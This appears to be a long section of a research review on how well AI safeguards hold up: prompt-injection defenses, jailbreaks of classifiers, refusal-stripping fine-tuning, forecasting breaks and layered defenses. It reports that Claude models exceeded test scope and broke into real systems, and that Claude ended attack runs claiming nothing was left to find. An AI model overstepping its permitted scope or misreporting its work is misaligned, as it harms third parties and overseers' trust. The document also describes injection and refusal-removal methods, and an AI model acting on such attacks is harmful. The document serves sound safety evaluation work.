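Nasr and colleagues left out of their study agents that plan their actions before reading untrusted text. Ordinary software outside the model controls what these agents may do, so they don't rely on a model to recognize a malicious instruction.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, presents a system of this kind with a proof. Every input has a trust level that depends on where it came from. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. If $r(x)$ is the trust level of input $x$, two rules do most of the work:

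$$r(\text{result}) = \min_i r(x_i), \qquad \text{act only if } r(\text{controlling inputs}) \ge \tau$$

Anything the model derives from several inputs gets the trust level of the least trusted one, and the software carries out an action only if every input that controls it has a trust level of at least $\tau$, a fixed threshold.

Suppose the operator asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. The model may follow this instruction and write the email, but the software won't send it because the instruction came from the web.

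Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text can't change which operation runs or authorize an action, even if the model's supplier secretly trained it to help the attacker. There are only a few trust levels, so Shkolnikov could check every case. The proof extends to chains of any length because combining more inputs can never raise the minimum trust level.

The proof assumes that the operator labels every input correctly and that nobody has tampered with the software that checks and carries out actions. That kind of software can also contain mistakes. During Anthropic's first bounty program, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company found an error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

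#### What the proof does not cover

Untrusted text can still influence what the model writes. To limit this, the system has the model rewrite each less trusted input as plain factual statements, without any commands, and label it with its source. Shkolnikov could only measure how well this works. With Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, the method raised the share of attacks that failed from 27% to 94%, while answer quality fell by about 4%. Under adaptive attack, 87% of attacks failed.

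That gap matters when a person acts on the answer. If a false bank account number from a web page ends up in a summary, the user may send money to it even though the software authorized no action. Untrusted text can also supply material for an action the user authorized, such as the contents of a report.

The guarantee also makes an agent less flexible. An assistant that reads about a cancelled flight can't book another on its own, because the reason for booking came from an untrusted source. The operator or user must have already authorized the booking.

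### Comparing the explanations

Data filtering and distillation seem to work because the capability is absent, or nearly so. This fits the conjecture by Zloczower and colleagues that attackers can unlock whatever harmful capability a released model still has. Of these explanations, only this one still applies once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone running the model can leave out the filters and monitoring software. If the capability is missing, an attacker has to teach the model the subject or supply the information in the prompt. Both are harder when the knowledge appears in only a few documents than when it is in any textbook, so data filtering probably works much better against some dangers than others.

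Constitutional Classifiers rely on limited access and on a defender who can respond. Limited access alone wasn't enough in the public challenge, where the filters stayed the same and somebody found a universal jailbreak within a week. Updating the filters helps only against attacks the company knows about, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak has no reason to report it. By contrast, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute describes passing jailbreaks on to companies, which then try to fix the problem and report back.

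The image defenses of 2018 were fixed programs, so a break was final. Anthropic can repair a filter after a break, but it can also loosen one that passed a test, as it did in August 2026. An evaluator therefore needs to know when the filter was tested and what the company has changed since.

A proof gives the firmest protection because it covers attacks nobody has thought of, but it requires a property that can be stated exactly, such as "No text from the web can authorize a payment." Nobody can state "The model never gives useful help with a weapon" that exactly, because it depends on what counts as useful and what the attacker already knows. Proofs therefore can't replace filtered data or classifiers for preventing that kind of help.

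### Have enough people attacked them?

Constitutional Classifiers have faced by far the most attackers. The three programs with published estimates total about 10,000 hours, and outside experts have also attacked the filters. Constitutional Classifiers are also the only one of these safeguards with confirmed universal jailbreaks. The evidence for filtered training data and for distillation comes from a handful of attacks that each method's designers ran, and one researcher both designed and tested the proof-based system. The safeguards with cleaner records have faced fewer attackers, so readers should be suspicious of those records.

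More attackers would affect the proven guarantee least. They might find a software error or a mislabelled input, but they couldn't get around the rule by writing a cleverer prompt. The part of the system that was only measured blocked 87% of adaptive attacks, and that rate could well fall with more attackers because no proof supports it.

Distillation is the safeguard that most needs further evidence. Its strongest results come from models with about 100 million parameters, and on the one realistic benchmark it did no better overall than some competing methods.

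The evidence for data filtering is stronger than its short record suggests, because the experiments included a comparison that RMU's and TAR's designers lacked. The same harmless fine-tuning that undid circuit breakers had no effect on the filtered models, so the test could detect hidden knowledge and there was no sign of it in those models. It is still uncertain how fast a determined attacker could teach a filtered model the subject from scratch. An outside group could measure this by searching over learning rates and schedules, as Hossain and colleagues did in TamperBench, and keeping the best run.

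## Estimating how long an unbroken safeguard will last

Suppose a company releases a new filter against prompt injection, and nobody has broken it yet. We can estimate whether somebody will by looking at what happened to similar safeguards, but the filter resembles several groups of safeguards with different track records.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases that someone uses to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. Any case belongs to many such classes, which often give different estimates, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use. John Venn discussed this reference class problem in the nineteenth century. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects every major theory of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. On this view, "the chance that the filter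 fails" is incomplete without a condition, such as "given that it is a classifier".

The broadest class to compare the new filter with is all published defenses. It has the most cases, but many of them work nothing like a filter. Counting only filters makes the cases more alike but leaves just a handful. Deployed products may be a better match if the company will keep repairing the filter after release. Designs with a mathematical proof are the best candidates for a separate class, but an ordinary filter doesn't belong in it.

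The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed using a statistical criterion to choose between classes, according to a blog at the University of Kent. The main candidate, Akaike's information criterion, favours dividing the cases into groups if this fits the record better, but penalizes each extra failure rate that has to be estimated. It can't help when attackers have broken every case, because a single rate of 100% already fits perfectly, so the criterion always selects the broadest class, whether or not the mechanism matters.

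### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a record into a forecast. Suppose a class has an unknown failure rate $p$, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. If attackers have broken $b$ of the $n$ cases they tried, the chance that they break the next one is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,b+1}(1-p)^{n-b}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,b}(1-p)^{n-b}\,dp} = \frac{b+1}{n+2}$$

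This amounts to adding one imaginary broken case and one imaginary unbroken case to the record. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defenses they tested, which gives a 13/14, or 93%, chance that the next one will be broken. One of the twelve, PIGuard, let through 71% of attacks, and if it is counted as unbroken, the estimate falls to 12/14, or 86%.

| Reference class | Broken | Forecast for the next case |
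|---|---|---|
| Language-model defenses tested by Nasr and colleagues | 12 of 12 | 93% |
| Image defenses in the studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 | 30 of 32 | 91% |
| The four filters among the twelve | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| The same four, with PIGuard as unbroken | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Agents controlled by rules outside the model | No settled record | 50% |

The last row has no data, so the rule gives 1/2, which reflects only a lack of evidence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says it is still unknown whether such designs can withstand a strong adaptive attack.

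The table omits deployed systems because their record depends on what counts as a break. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. But in June 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. Anthropic classed the jailbreak that had alarmed the US government as potentially narrow.

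The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) warns about claims of this form in cryptography. Anyone can say that no known attack meets certain criteria if those criteria exclude every known attack. Anthropic had at least defined universal jailbreaks before this dispute, so it did not invent the distinction to explain away a failure. Still, a forecast about universal jailbreaks gives a user little information about narrow ones.

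#### How many independent cases?

The rule treats each case as independent, but many defenses are variations on a few ideas. Zloczower and colleagues grouped fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning into two strategies that share a weakness. If a record of related defenses counts as only two independent cases, both broken, the forecast is 3/4.

Having fewer independent cases increases the uncertainty even more than the forecast implies. With twelve independent cases, all broken, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate of the class is above 79%. With only two, both broken, the threshold for the same probability drops to 37%.

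Adding more cases of the same kind barely changes the forecast. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another audit that bypassed all eight prompt-injection defenses it examined. If none of the eight overlaps with Nasr and colleagues' twelve, the record becomes 20 of 20 and the forecast rises from 93% to 95%.

### Which defenses get attacked

Attackers choose their targets partly by what they can publish. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so they publish attacks on groups of defenses that share a weakness. A failed attack is presumably even harder to publish.

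This can distort the record a great deal. Suppose that half of all the defenses that researchers attack would break, and that the researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten. The published failure rate is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 91\%$$

That matches the record for image defenses, although half the defenses in this example held up.

Some of the real studies are less vulnerable to this problem. Tramèr and colleagues published every evaluation they started, though they had chosen which thirteen defenses to study. Athalye and colleagues came closest to an unselected sample, because they evaluated all nine of one conference's defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They broke seven, counting one partial break. The rule of succession then gives 8/11, or 73%. For a new defense without a proof, this is probably a fairer starting point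 than 93%, although it rests on nine defenses for image classifiers from 2018.

Counting every unbroken defense as a success would bias the estimate in the other direction, making new defenses look far too safe. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published image defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Their deliberately over-inclusive automated search found 1,652 papers that might propose an image defense. They narrowed these by hand to 211 distinct defenses with public code, but could get only 46 papers' defenses to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Many defenses are therefore unbroken because nobody has tried to break them, or because nobody could get the code to work.

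### From whether to when

A company that plans to replace its filter in a year doesn't need it to last forever. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last from its age alone. Suppose a safeguard has survived for a time $s$ and will have a total lifetime $T$. If the observer has arrived at a random moment in that lifetime, the fraction $s/T$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The safeguard lasts a further time $t$ if $T > s + t$, or equivalently if $s/T < s/(s+t)$, so

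$$\Pr[\text{lasts a further } t] = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

After six unbroken months, the chance of lasting another year is 6/(6 + 12), or one in three.

The rule assumes that we evaluate a safeguard at a random moment in its lifetime, which is doubtful, since people tend to evaluate a safeguard because it is new. For a defense published yesterday, the rule gives a 1 in 366 chance of lasting another year, which is far too pessimistic even for this field.

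The alternative is to estimate a hazard rate, the rate at which safeguards that have survived so far are now failing. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, a safeguard of any age has probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ of lasting a further time $t$. Cryptographers have faced the same question about new ciphers, and they have better records. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, cites an estimate, based on 15 entries in one contest, that a cipher has about a one-in-three chance of a public break within 12 months. If that rate stayed constant, an unbroken cipher would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving each further year.

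| Age so far | Chance of another year, Gott's rule | Chance of another year, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 67% |
| 2 years | 67% | 67% |
| 10 years | 91% | 67% |

Under Gott's rule, the hazard falls as a safeguard ages. This makes sense if a class contains both weak and strong designs, because attackers break the weak ones early and the survivors are stronger on average.

Bernstein's main data allow a rough test. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 entries in a contest to find encryption and signature schemes that quantum computers could not break. Attackers broke 21 of them, or 30%, in the first round, which lasted a little over a year. In the nearly five years from then to December 2023, they broke 12 of the remaining 48, or about 6% a year, so the hazard had fallen sharply.

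The failure rate fell faster than Gott's rule would suggest. The rule would have given a scheme that survived the first round about an 18% chance of lasting until December 2023, but 75% of those schemes did. This may be partly because attackers lost interest in schemes NIST had dropped. Bernstein also warns that the figures count only known failures.

A low hazard rate can jump when somebody has a new idea. SIKE, one of the 69, was still unbroken when it reached the fourth round in 2022. A few weeks later, researchers published an attack that broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

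### Counting attacker effort

Calendar time matters mainly because attackers use it, so it is better to measure their effort directly. In Gott's formula, $s$ can stand for the hours of skilled attack that a safeguard has survived and $t$ for the hours still to come. If nobody has attacked a safeguard, $s = 0$ even if it is ten years old, and its estimated chance of surviving any attack is zero. Its age is therefore no evidence that it will hold, though the estimate doesn't prove that it will fail.

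For the newest Constitutional Classifiers, which survived 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, Gott's rule gives an even chance of surviving another 1,736. Assuming a constant hazard per hour also gives reason for caution, because attackers who found a universal jailbreak every 580 hours on average would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours.

The NIST contest shows how much attackers' attention can affect whether a scheme stays unbroken. Of the 48 schemes that survived the first round, NIST chose 28 for the second. By December 2023, attackers had broken 10 of those 28, or 36%, but only 2 of the 20 that NIST had passed over. NIST's experts may have picked weaker schemes, but it seems more likely that attackers concentrated on the schemes still in the contest.

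In 2026 an AI model broke KINDI, one of the 18 schemes that had been left alone, by exploiting a flaw in its design. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) report the attack in *CryptanalysisBench* and point out that schemes eliminated early have often received little scrutiny.

Effort is harder to measure than time. An hour of work by a specialist is worth more than an hour by a beginner, and ten people who try the same idea accomplish little more than one. The forecast can also become impossible to disprove. Bernstein describes a model in which every scheme is breakable and the chance of finding the break approaches 100% as people spend more time searching, at a rate that differs for each scheme. A break supports this model, but evaluators can always explain survival by saying that nobody has searched for long enough. To make a forecast that could turn out wrong, an evaluator has to choose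 a rate before seeing the result.

### When AI does the attacking

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that entered a later NIST contest. Experts reviewed it over two years and two rounds without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance.

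Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until the model did. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a key fell from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. But its designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, which would have removed much of its appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) notes that they withdrew it.

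When HAWK had gone two years unbroken, Gott's rule would have given it a 96% chance of surviving another month. One miss doesn't refute a 96% forecast, and HAWK is also a selected case, because it is famous for the attack that worked. How often AI models succeed in attacking a fixed list of targets is a better guide.

Fluri and colleagues gave five models 142 schemes, almost none of which had a known practical attack. The models broke 14 at full strength, but ten of those breaks relied on programming errors and two on gaps in the specification. Only two, including the break of KINDI, exploited a flaw in the design. The runs were relatively cheap, and the models often identified the right attack but ran out of time to make it work, so a larger budget might have produced more breaks.

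The choice of model made a large difference. When Fluri and colleagues also counted deliberately weakened versions, Claude Mythos 5 broke 61 of the 142 schemes and GLM-5.2 broke 24. Surviving many hours of attack by last year's models may therefore be weak evidence that a safeguard can withstand newer ones.

An AI attacker can also give up too soon. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, Claude ended its first runs and reported that there was nothing to find. After more encouragement, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

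#### AI against machine-learning defenses

Breaking a cipher is an unusually well-defined task for an AI model, because a program can check whether the attack works. A program can also check attacks on image defenses. By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of real image defenses, up from 21% for the best agent a few months earlier. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%. Those models are now more than a year old, so the current figure is probably higher.

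For language models, the agents in *Claudini* improved on more than 30 published attack methods, mostly by recombining and tuning them. The agents did much worse when they started with only one method. This suggests that AI can quickly try everything already known against a new safeguard. HAWK suggests that it will sometimes also find something new.

If AI increases the effort that attackers put in, past survival times become less reassuring. Suppose a safeguard has survived six months of attack, and attackers work ten times as hard over the next year. That year is equivalent to 120 months of attack at the old pace. Gott's rule gives the safeguard a 6/(6 + 120), or 5%, chance of surviving the year, compared with 33% at the old pace.

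Defenders can use the same tools. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compares how well AI agents exploit and repair software in five environments, and finds that which side is stronger depends on the environment, the agent and the type of weakness. A developer could run automated attacks before release and drop a safeguard that fails. If enough developers did this, published safeguards would break less often than in the past, even with stronger attackers.

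### When to depart from the record

One objection to all these forecasts is that they depend too much on the choice of reference class. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce this problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A regulator who assessed hundreds of safeguards could check whether about 80% of those given an 80% chance of breaking did break, but a company with one filter could not.

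The older records may also be a poor guide to language models, whose security problems Rando and colleagues consider harder to solve and harder to evaluate. If they are right, more safeguards should be breakable, but researchers may take longer to discover the breaks because evaluation is harder.

The record of earlier safeguards is still a useful starting point, as long as evidence about the particular safeguard can change the estimate. A forecast of 93% means odds of about 13 to 1 that the safeguard is breakable. Nasr and colleagues' automated search finds 69% of real weaknesses. If an attack with that success rate fails, the odds drop to about 4 to 1, which is still an 80% chance that the safeguard is breakable. If an attack that finds 99% of real weaknesses fails, the chance drops to about 12%.

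Passing a strong enough test should therefore outweigh even a very bad record for that class of safeguard, but the evaluator needs a reason to believe the test is strong, such as the same attack's success on a model with a known weakness. One working attack within the threat model shows that the safeguard is broken, however good the record of its class.

Evidence about the mechanism can justify moving a safeguard to a different class. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models don't belong with unlearned models, because fine-tuning that exposed hidden knowledge in other models exposed none in these. A designer's explanation of why a method is different is much weaker evidence, since RMU and TAR came with such explanations too and were still broken.

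A proof can override the record only for the property it covers, and only if it is correct. KINDI had a published security proof, but one step was wrong, and the AI model's attack exploited the error. Even a correct proof depends on its assumptions. The cr.yp.to blog describes a 2012 paper that claimed very strong guarantees for a type of encryption by assuming that certain mathematical problems were hard. Later attacks weakened that assumption so much that, according to the blog, no expert would now recommend relying on it.

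## Deciding what may depend on a safeguard that has not been broken

A developer releasing a new model, or a regulator who must approve it, usually has to decide before finding out whether anyone will break the latest safeguard. They can choose how much their decision depends on it. The table lists their options from least to most trust in the safeguard.

| Option | The decision turns out well if | Evidence needed |
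|---|---|---|
| Assume that the safeguard fails | The model is acceptable without it | Tests of the model with the safeguard removed |
| Credit it with raising the attacker's cost | Enough attackers give up, or the delay is long enough to be useful | The cost of the cheapest attack that skilled outsiders can find, and whether others can reuse it |
| Rely on it to prevent the harm | Nobody capable of the harm gets through | A bounded claim that covers the attackers the model will face, backed by a proof or by failed outside attacks strong enough to find a real weakness |

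Suppose an evaluator gives a safeguard an 80% chance of failing, and failure would allow the full harm. The safeguard then reduces the expected harm by only a fifth. That may be enough if the harm is a rude answer, but it is a poor reason to release a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

### Testing with the safeguards removed

The most cautious option is to test the model without the safeguard, which avoids having to predict whether the safeguard will hold. The evaluator removes it, tries to get the most dangerous performance out of the model, and judges whether that would be acceptable in an attacker's hands. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and the evaluator can leave out a separate filter. If the safeguard consists of filtering the training data, the evaluator can't switch it off and has to try to teach the model the missing subject instead.

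*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before a developer releases a model's weights. Until recently, few developers seem to have run them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

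Such tests carry their own risks. In one UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which a configuration error connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet and Claude models broke into real systems. Testers who remove safeguards therefore need containment that works however the model behaves.

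### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make its larger version as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

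They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing the model's general ability. They also trained the model on biology with a web browser and on 264 hacking challenges.

On a biology test of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

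OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had already placed below the "High" level in its risk policy. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The paper's summary, that the altered model underperforms o3, fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's.

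The hacking training hardly helped. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not someone searching open-source code in private.

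#### How far the result goes

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, and they don't depend on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests. But the argument has the same weakness as a claim about an unbroken safeguard. It relies on testers having tried and failed to get dangerous performance out of a model, so it is only as strong as their attempt, and these testers worked for the company that wanted to release the model. They did use OpenAI's most effective training methods and list ways their attempt might have fallen short. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

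They did check one part of that filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Reducing the data on a subject is evidently not enough to remove the capability. O'Brien and colleagues got their much better results by targeting the hazardous text itself.

Wallace and colleagues also judged that the release would add little to what people could already download. They may even have overstated the addition, because they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. But small additions can accumulate into a large one. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the best open-weight model before it, every release looks harmless by this standard, yet the total rise is 20 points. The group therefore recommends considering the absolute level of risk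 as well.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Testers can at least check, as Deeb and Roger did, that their methods bring out an ability they know the model has.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The software that Dombrowski and colleagues published lets anyone run a cheaper version of this test. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability $D$ before and after removing the safeguards:

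$$D = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = D_{\text{stripped}} - D_{\text{released}}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on the WMDP questions. Compliance is the share of 283 openly dangerous biology requests that the model answers. Grading the dangerous answers for correctness would be more direct, but a public answer key would itself be hazardous.

The group tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by abliteration. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the modified models complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy. Among the Llama models, accuracy on biology rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%.

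If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the gap is about 0.50 for the smallest of these models and 0.77 for the largest. With the safeguards on, $D$ stayed below 0.05 for most models of every size, so an evaluator who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between a 1-billion-parameter model and one 400 times larger.

The formula probably understates how much the danger grows. A model can score in the forties on the biology questions without knowing any biology, so one that scores 55% may know little. The formula could also overstate the danger at every size, because a model may be worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place.

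A tester who removes a safeguard only by fine-tuning could underestimate what an attacker would end up with. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while abliteration left them nearly unchanged. The damage from fine-tuning did not show up in the multiple-choice scores.

Dombrowski and colleagues studied two model families with ordinary refusal training, but none with a tamper-resistant design. For models like these, a large gap means that only the refusals keep a user from the capability. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may have little of the capability, the safeguard may have resisted removal, or the tester may have done a poor job of removing it.

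### Is it worth making attacks expensive?

If the model is too dangerous without its safeguard, the developer has to get some benefit from the safeguard or withhold the model. The more modest hope is that attackers will have to spend time and money to break the safeguard.

Supporters point out that most people who might misuse a model are not experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. When an attack takes more resources, fewer people can carry it out, and a delay gives everyone else time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute found that breaking one closed model took ten minutes of expert work, while breaking another took seven hours. On this view, that increase is real progress even though both models broke.

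Critics reply that for open-weight models, it only matters how hard a safeguard is for the most capable attacker to remove, because anyone can then copy the altered model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight release irreversible for this reason, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise says there is "no undo button". Altered models already circulate. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

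Suppose 1,000 people independently try to strip a model, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

Suppose 1,000 people try to break a safeguard and, on average, five succeed. If a break helps only the person who made it, the safeguard has stopped the other 995. But if one of the five posts the altered model online, the safeguard has only briefly delayed the others, because they can download that model.

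Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to whether others can copy a break and whether the defender can repair the safeguard.

| | The defender can patch | The defender cannot patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Each use takes new work** | A jailbreak of a hosted model that the attacker must redo for every question. Every attacker pays each time, and the company can raise the price. | Paraphrasing watermarked texts that are already in circulation. Each text costs a little, and the price never rises. |
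| **Others can copy the break** | A universal jailbreak of a hosted model. One attacker pays, and the others benefit until the company notices. | An altered open-weight model. One attacker pays once, and everyone else benefits permanently. |

A safeguard's value against universal jailbreaks depends on how fast the company reacts to them. Suppose each jailbreak costs $14,000 to find. If the company detects and fixes every one within a week, attackers have to spend about $728,000 to keep their access for a year. If it never notices, they spend $14,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which would make the closed models cheaper to attack.

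Delaying the removal of a safeguard can have some value even for open weights. If the first copy without the safeguard appears two years after release, people may by then have better models to download, so the copy adds little to what they can do. This is reassuring only if those other models are safe to have publicly available.

A successful published attack puts an upper limit on the cost of breaking a safeguard. If an attack succeeds for $14,000, a cheaper one may still exist, and failed attacks don't establish a minimum cost.

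### Adding a second layer

Companies usually combine safeguards, and the benefit depends on whether they fail together. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attacks and a separate filter also stops 90%. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get through both. If the same attacks defeat both, 10% get through and the filter has added nothing. In general,

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = \Pr[\text{first fails}] \times \Pr[\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}]$$

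To get the last term, an evaluator has to test the filter on the attacks that beat the refusals, not just on its own. If 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the refusals and 40 of those also pass the filter, the combined rate is 4%. Independence would predict 1% if the filter on its own misses 10% of attacks.

Two layers are likely to fail together if their developers trained them on similar examples, or if both detect the same kind of wording. An attacker will also search for a way past both. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered data with circuit breakers, and an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied a hazardous passage got past the combination.

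Even a true 1% is an average over a list of attacks. Someone who finds an attack in that 1% can keep using it.

The calculation also assumes that both layers are running. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised one of its assessments of chemical and biological risk as a result. In the example above, if traffic does not pass through the filter, the remaining layer fails 10% of the time, whatever the tests of the full system found. An attacker running an open-weight model can leave out every layer outside the weights.

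### When limited ability keeps the risk low

A model can also be safe for now because it isn't capable enough to do the harm, which is easy to mistake for a success of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. It based this partly on the view that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, and partly on alignment training, monitoring and measures to block harmful actions.

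METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

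To see what such a finding implies for later models, let $C$ be the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards failed, and $p$ the chance that they fail. The risk is roughly $C \times p$. With invented figures:

| | $C$ | $p$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| A more capable model, same safeguards | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| A more capable model, same risk as today | 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

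The safeguards in the first row are poor, but the risk is low. Before the more capable model is in use, the developer has to make these safeguards fifty times less likely to fail, or the risk will rise.

If a model could hardly have caused a catastrophe, a year without one is nearly as likely with bad safeguards as with good ones, so the developer can't use that year as evidence that the safeguards will hold for the next model. Each new model needs to be tested with the safeguards removed, and the developer should decide beforehand which results would mean that it can no longer assume the safeguards fail.

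Capability tests are also becoming less reassuring. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models could not yet automate research to a dangerous degree. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR judged its conclusion inadequately supported. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic lists possible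 sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its August argument.

A company that hosts its model can restrict access after a worrying result. Developers of open-weight models can't do this once the weights are released, and attackers can later apply better tools and training methods to those weights, so these developers have to leave a wider safety margin at release. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. If they did, a developer could no longer justify a release by showing that the model would be safe enough even if its safeguards failed, and would need a safeguard that still works when attackers have the weights.
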